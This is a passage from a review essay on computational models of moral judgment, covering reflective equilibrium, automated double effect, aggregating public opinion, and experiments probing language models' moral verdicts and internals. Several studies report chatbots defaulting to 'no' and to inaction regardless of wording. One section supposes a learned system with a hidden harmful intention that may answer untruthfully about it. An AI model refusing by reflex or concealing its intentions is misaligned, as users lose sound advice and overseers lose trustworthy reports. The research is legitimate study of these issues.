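| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Centaur responded to the changes more than the GPT models did, but it did no better than the model it was based on, so its training on psychology experiments apparently did not help here. Some of the reworded scenarios are bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed widely about them. All four language models are old by current standards, and newer ones may respond to more of the differences.

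The result still shows a risk in automation, because the program looks only for choices that Centaur predicts better than the simple model does. If neither model accounts for the difference between shaming and shaving, the program will find nothing to repair. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that language models' choices follow many of the same preferences as those of Moral Machine users, but in an exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing form. A modeller who used such a system as the guide would make the simple model's predictions overconfident.

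Schröder and colleagues also report that Bowers and others doubt anyone can extract a psychological theory from Centaur. Binz's program partly answers this objection, because the theory is in the short rewritten code, not in Centaur. Researchers can test that code on new human data even if the system that suggested it was unreliable.

Another project would learn a separate program for each person. According to the John Templeton Foundation's website, which reports no results yet, researchers plan to collect audio journals, questionnaires about values, and decisions in hundreds of realistic dilemmas. They will then use Bayesian program learning, which searches for programs that would produce the observed decisions and usually favours simpler ones. The project's term for these programs is "algorithmic moral grammars". Mikhail wrote one set of rules for everyone, whereas this method would infer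 rules from each person's choices and could reveal people who weigh the same facts differently.

### Everyday judgments

A method that learns from data is limited by the range of cases in that data, and few people ever have to choose which pedestrians die. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. People labelled 5,090 posts using a list of 29 types of dilemma, and a program learned from these labels to classify the rest.

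In 44% of the Reddit posts, someone had done, or wanted to do, something that a person close to them disapproved of, and in 24% someone had failed to do something that such a person expected. Commenters were harshest about dishonesty, such as cheating and revealing secrets. The features that dominate trolley models were not the main concerns. A model of these judgments would need to represent relationships, promises and expectations, which the Moral Machine leaves out. Reddit's users are younger than the general population, but Yudkin and colleagues found similar dilemmas in a representative sample of 510 Americans. Their classification shows what a model should cover, but not how people reach a verdict.

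Delphi, a language model trained on 1.75 million everyday moral judgments, mostly by educated American crowd workers, predicts moral verdicts, so a modeller could use it as the flexible guide for everyday cases, as Agrawal and colleagues used their network. But small changes in wording can make its verdicts wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes the finding of Delphi's developers that it labelled genocide wrong but committing genocide "if it creates jobs" okay. If a simple model's verdict differed from Delphi's in that case, the modeller should not revise the simple model.

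*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for a more limited task. The researchers collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios involving six kinds of action that break rules against killing, deceiving or breaking the law. Participants could blame the action, support it or remain neutral. For each kind of action, the system groups scenarios that drew a similar spread of answers, and a language model helps to identify what the scenarios in each group have in common. One group might contain lies that protect someone, and another lies told for profit. People can inspect these groups, but the small sample makes it hard to know how far the groups would apply to other populations.

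Verdicts from online forums are also harder to interpret because people can see what others think before giving their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such information in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with 54,827 verdicts. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, either saw information about other people's verdicts or did an unrelated task, and then judged the dilemmas again.

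After the unrelated task, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgments. When they learned how many Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, they did so in 15.9% of judgments. Seeing others' opinions also made some participants more confident, even though they saw no arguments.

Conformity among commenters could bias a model fitted to forum comments. If the first few commenters condemn someone for missing a wedding, later commenters may join in, and the model will then overestimate how much people object to missing weddings. Chen and colleagues recorded each participant's verdict before showing any information about others, so a modeller could use those first answers to check for this error, but only for 135 dilemmas.

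## Using tested models to build and examine machines

Designers can build the principles of a tested model into a machine, either as people apply them or in a corrected form. They can also use the model, or the experiments behind it, to examine an existing machine. The first use is complicated because how people judge can differ from what is right. The second has recently focused on language models, which many people now ask for moral advice even though nobody programmed them with moral rules.

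### Computational reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust principles and intuitions until the two agree. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues propose a version for machines, in which researchers write the principles as logic, formulas or code and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on test cases, which may be toy examples, extreme cases, real cases or simulations. When a principle and an intuition conflict, the researchers change or abandon one of them and test again.

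Their extended example is kidney exchange, where the program uses public preferences to choose between matchings with the same number of transplants. In an invented case, one matching gives the last kidney to Carl, who has no other illness, and another gives it to Dora, who also has diabetes. If the public preferences lead the program to favour patients in better general health, it chooses the matching that includes Carl.

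Poorer patients are likely to have more additional illnesses, so over thousands of decisions the program may pass them over more often than richer ones, even if its choice between any two patients seems reasonable. This pattern wouldn't show in a single case, so researchers have to run the program on data about many patients. Awad and colleagues also suggest looking for knock-on effects, since untreated kidney failure can make it harder to get a job. If the program disadvantages the poor, its designers revise the principle and repeat the tests. They might, for example, count only illnesses that make a transplant less likely to succeed.

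The method has no rule for deciding whether to revise the principle or set aside the intuition when the two conflict. If the public prefers healthier patients and a principle of equal access forbids that preference, one team could weaken the principle and another could disregard the preference. Both would reach an equilibrium, but their machines would give kidneys to different people. Awad and colleagues leave the choice to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work".

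### Building double effect into a machine

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord instead started from a principle, the doctrine of double effect, which they chose partly because of evidence that ordinary people's judgments follow it. Their 2017 paper, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expresses the doctrine in a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes and intends. Their program's conditions are close to Mikhail's, but it checks separately that the agent intends no bad effect and that no bad effect is a means to a good one. It also requires the net benefit to exceed a set threshold. They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been otherwise.

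To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does not, the program classifies the harm as a means. This test is cruder than Kleiman-Weiner's removal test, which removes an outcome but leaves the people and objects in place. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that their test becomes unintuitive when someone breaks a window by hitting it with a bat, because deleting everything involved in the blow deletes the window too.

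They ran the program on a switch case and a footbridge case, each with two people in danger. Each death counts as −1, so a net saving of one life exceeds the threshold of 0.5. In the switch case, the two people survive even if the program deletes the man on the side track, so his death is a side effect and the program permits the switch. In the footbridge case, deleting the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so he is a means of saving the two and the program forbids the push. The check for means took about half a second for the switch and a twentieth of a second for the push.

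The man in the loop case is also a means by this test, so the program would forbid turning the trolley. About half of the participants in Hauser's and Mikhail's studies allowed it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a more permissive rule, the doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. A designer cannot choose between the two rules from the human data alone, because people are divided.

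The condition about intentions is the hardest to apply to other machines. In these simulations, the programmers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and the program worked out the agent's intention from that. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no such explicit obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars behave identically in this case, but only the car without that intention satisfies double effect. An engineer checking an existing system therefore needs access to its intentions. If the system is a complete black box, the engineer can only ask it what it intends, and the answer may not be truthful.

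*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a recent review of the field, classifies systems by the source of their ethical guidance, how they reach decisions and how researchers evaluate them. It lists double effect among the general rules, with Kant's categorical imperative and Asimov's laws of robotics, and the Moral Machine among the surveys of the public. Computational reflective equilibrium draws on both kinds of source. The review also separates evaluation against a normative standard from evaluation against human judgments, and a machine can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

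### From what people judge to what a machine should do

A German commission on self-driving cars, established in 2016, had to consider what a car should do when it can save one person only at the expense of another. Awad and colleagues report that the commission prohibited using the victims' ages in such decisions, while surveys found that the public would usually spare the young over the old. Most Moral Machine users still favoured the young when they could set a slider to equal treatment, so the forced choices in the Moral Machine do not fully explain this disagreement. A car that copied an accurate model of those users would break the commission's rule.

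Better data would not resolve the conflict. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Most people would spare the child" is a fact about people. To conclude that a car ought to spare the child, a designer must add a premise such as "machines ought to share our values". The argument is then valid, but the designer has to defend the new premise, which no survey can do. The paper adds that designers who remove biased judgments from the training data need a principle for recognising bias, and that taking this principle from the same data would be circular.

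In 2018, Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, made a broader case against relying on intuitions. Their target was a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns rules from the intuitions of professional ethicists. In one example, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. It scores each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy:

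| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Do not notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The ethicists say the system should not notify anyone. It uses many such verdicts to learn a general rule about when to challenge a patient's decision.

Hooker and Kim object that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant details, and that ethicists' intuitions appear no more reliable than other people's. They also point out that engineers build self-driving cars partly to avoid human error, so it would be odd to copy human judgment into them. And the system has no guidance when the ethicists disagree, although a machine may still have to act.

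Hooker and Kim also object to adding up scores. Suppose a company could please 10,000 stockholders by falsely testifying against a manager and sending her to prison. If each stockholder gains 1 unit, the system can reject the plan only by scoring the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 or lower. With one stockholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should matter more when more people would profit from violating it. The objection is good, but they assume that framing the manager is wrong however many people benefit, which many readers will accept because it seems obvious. So they are themselves testing a formal principle against an intuition, as in reflective equilibrium.

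Their alternative begins with the reasons for an action. Someone steals a watch because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and the thief could no longer get away with it. The reasons for the theft are therefore inconsistent with everyone acting on them. In symbols, agent a may do A for reasons C only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

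Here ◇ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ∀x means "for everyone". The formula requires that a can rationally believe it is physically possible to act on these reasons while everyone else who has them does the same.

This resembles the universalisation in Levine's fishing experiments, but the two can disagree. Many participants opposed the tour-boat owner's use of motor oil, which this formula alone does not forbid because universal use would not defeat his purpose. Levine's model left open how to choose the principle to universalise. Hooker and Kim require the principle to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasons. "Anyone named John may use the hook on 17 July" fails this test unless John would refuse to use the hook on 18 July.

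Kim, Hooker and Donaldson use the same formula to assign separate roles to principles and data. The principle determines which factual question to ask, such as whether shops would tighten security if theft became common, and a machine can learn the answer from evidence. People's opinions about theft can count among the relevant facts, but they cannot justify the principle.

### Letting the public decide

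Designers who doubt that philosophers will ever agree on principles may prefer to combine many people's judgments by voting or averaging. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that someone must still make moral decisions about whose judgments count, how to measure them and how to combine them. These decisions may be harder to notice inside a learned model than in an explicit rule.

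One of their examples is a program that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child from a social network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people rate how much better it would be to leave the picture up. Three answer +1 and two answer −4. A majority vote leaves the picture up, but the average is −1, which favours removing it. Whoever chooses the voting method makes a moral decision, because the ratings alone cannot determine whether a strong objection should outweigh a mild preference.

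Baum and Slavkovik accept that combining judgments is sometimes helpful. A defender of combining them could add that people who disagree about morality may still agree on a fair procedure, as they do when they accept an election result. Shifting the disagreement from morality to the choice of procedure would then be progress, provided that the designers disclose which procedure they chose and why.

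Another reply is to use the judgments people would make under better conditions. For kidney exchange, Awad and colleagues describe researchers who first ask the public which features are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then learn weights only for the relevant features and correct them using evidence about what unbiased participants would choose. Information can also change opinions, since most people do not know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is for patients waiting for a kidney, or how long someone can live on it.

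This method can correct ignorance and prejudices that people themselves reject. It does not settle the German case, because well-informed people might still consider age relevant. The public and the commission disagree about whether that preference is a bias. Awad and colleagues suggest a more limited role for public opinion, breaking ties between opposing normative views. They also defend modelling human judgment as a starting point for improvement, because many normative systems are based on human intuitions and agree with many widely shared judgments.

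### Giving language models experiments designed for people

Experiments designed to test theories of human judgment can also show what a language model responds to. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 50 stories around a fixed causal structure. Each story had eight versions, varying whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. In one story, an architect renovates a park, which temporarily deprives the residents of a place they love.

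They then compared the ratings of 100 people with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on ten of the stories. Both the people and the models found the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means or was avoidable. In people's permissibility ratings, the difference between means and side effects was small, at 0.09, compared with 0.24 between avoidable and unavoidable harm. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it and, if anything, found it slightly more permissible.

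The effect may be small partly because the stories did not separate means from side effects well. In the "means" version of the park story, the renovation requires closing the space. But Noor's plan would work just as well if nobody missed the park, so by the removal test the residents' disappointment is a side effect. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably write both kinds of story in one attempt.

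Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that several models exaggerated the preferences people showed in the Moral Machine. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, then showed that such comparisons could depend on details as trivial as labeling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", which could change a model's answers. They therefore concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments did not hold. Careful researchers now vary the labels, order and wording and average the results.

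Wording can also affect moral advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when acting would be no worse. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

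According to PsyPost, the final study compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with its chatbot version and with Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. The results suggested that the biases come from the extra training that turns a base model into a chatbot. If so, they are not simply copies of human biases in the training text.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version of a story, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the other, he will kill it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer lives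 in the first version and dies in the second. In three families of models, the larger model was less likely to answer "no" to both questions.

| Family | Smaller model | "No" to both | Larger model | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion parameters | 55% | 27 billion | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 49% | 70 billion | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 27% | 27 billion | 17% |

These figures probably overstate how common the bias is. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from each of five philosophies, including utilitarianism and Kantianism. The average rate for the eight models they tested was about 30% on these scenarios, but 17% on a random selection from the full set. The design also cannot separate the two biases that Cheung found, because doing nothing is always the "no" answer. A model that merely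 favoured the word "no" would appear to favour inaction.

Prompts that told the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes made the models more likely to answer "yes" to both versions. A tester who counted only double "no" answers could mistake this opposite bias for an improvement.

### Do language models change their minds as people do?

A language model may agree with people about a case but react differently from them when the case changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas, each with one option that breaks a moral rule. They added details known to affect human judgment, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. For example, someone who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for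 a stranger might do it for their own child.

Each kind of detail made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to the benefits. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family had the largest effect (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and benefits (8).

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether its judgments would shift on the same dilemmas as theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the original cases, but its shifts in response to family correlated with theirs at only 0.09. An older model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed on 35% of the original cases, yet its shifts in response to suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. With only 20 dilemmas, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the ranking of individual models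 is unreliable. The study still shows why a test should change the cases instead of only counting correct answers. A hospital that chose an advice system because it agreed with doctors on standard cases could find that it disagreed with them once a patient's family became involved.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could make a model more or less sensitive to such details by adjusting its internal activity. Whether a legal adviser or a personal assistant should be more sensitive is again a normative question.

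### Is a moral judgment the sum of its parts?

Many formulas in this field add up features. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do something similar when judging a person who has done more than one thing. They asked ten models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two.

They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each act starts with 1,000 points. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The researchers rated 229 single acts in this way, then 160 people described by two acts each, using 29,134 choices in all. They then predicted each person's rating from the ratings of the two acts:

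person's rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

The researchers fitted β and α separately for each model. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variation in people's ratings, but almost any rule that took both acts into account would produce a relationship this strong. To test addition itself, they compared groups of people whose acts had nearly the same total. One group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, like someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger but once punched a friend in an argument. The other combined two minor virtues, such as returning a lost wallet.

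| Group | Average sum of act ratings | Average rating of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2,119 | 1,098 |
| Two minor virtues | 2,120 | 1,063 |

All ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average, whereas simple addition would have given the two groups nearly equal ratings. By the usual Elo formula, a person with a 35-point advantage wins about 55% of comparisons, so the extra weight on the extreme act is consistent across models but modest. The result held when the researchers replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, and when they removed acts that had won or lost every comparison, whose ratings might understate how extreme they were.

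Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. When one person's acts were clearly better, participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. On five comparisons of the kind in the table, all ten models favoured the same person each time, but participants agreed with them only 62% of the time, and the margin of error included an even split. The study therefore cannot show whether people give extreme acts the same extra weight, but it does show that the models agree where people are divided. A user who consulted several of these systems could mistake their agreement for a consensus among people.

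### Is a language model a theory of human judgment?

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of participants in psychology experiments. A language model that predicted human judgments well enough might seem to be a computational model of those judgments. It takes a description of a case and returns a judgment, and it can handle far more kinds of cases than Mikhail's rules can.

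However, a language model's parameters do not stand for anything in a theory of moral judgment. When the invented formula for the means/side-effect hypothesis fails on the loop case, a researcher can adjust its penalty for harm as a means. A developer can correct a language model's errors by training it on more examples, but the correction does not reveal which assumption about moral judgment was wrong, because the model contains no explicit account of moral judgment.

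Predicting people's judgments well also does not show that a language model reaches its answers the way people do. In experiments by Sauter and Schirmer and by Schröder, models' answers could match people's on a case but differ from them when the case was changed.

A language model is more like another participant than a theory, and researchers can question it as often as they like. Zhang's finding that extreme acts receive extra weight is a small theory of how ten language models judge character. It suggests a hypothesis about people, but only experiments with people can confirm it. Similarly, the theory in Agrawal's work on the Moral Machine data was the list of principles that the researchers wrote down, not the neural network they used as a guide.

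### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also measure what the parts of a language model do more directly than they can with people. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 fairly small models to find out whether they have separate mechanisms for moral judgment. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people, with some regarding morality as a domain of its own and others as one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct.

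Researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one detail, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, while others concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Each model completed the phrases with a verdict. The researchers then copied the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, from the model's run on one phrase into its run on the other. If the verdict changed, that head had helped to produce it.

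In every model, the ten heads that the researchers identified as most important for moral verdicts were about as important for other verdicts. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. On 400 scenarios from a separate test of ethical judgment, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for removing ten random heads.

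These models therefore use largely the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark. They still represent the difference, since they could usually identify which standard a phrase involved. In seven of eight models, removing this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. The experiment shows that a system can tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct without a separate moral faculty like the one Mikhail proposes, but it cannot settle whether people have one.

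Liga and colleagues also examined patterns of internal activity that seemed to mark moral content. Most of these patterns responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, not to what the phrase was about. An engineer checking whether a language model complies with double effect could make the same mistake when looking for its intentions. A pattern that appears whenever the model plans to cause harm might only be responding to words such as "harm" or "intend". To rule this out, the engineer would need cases with the words but not the intention, and cases with the intention but not the words.
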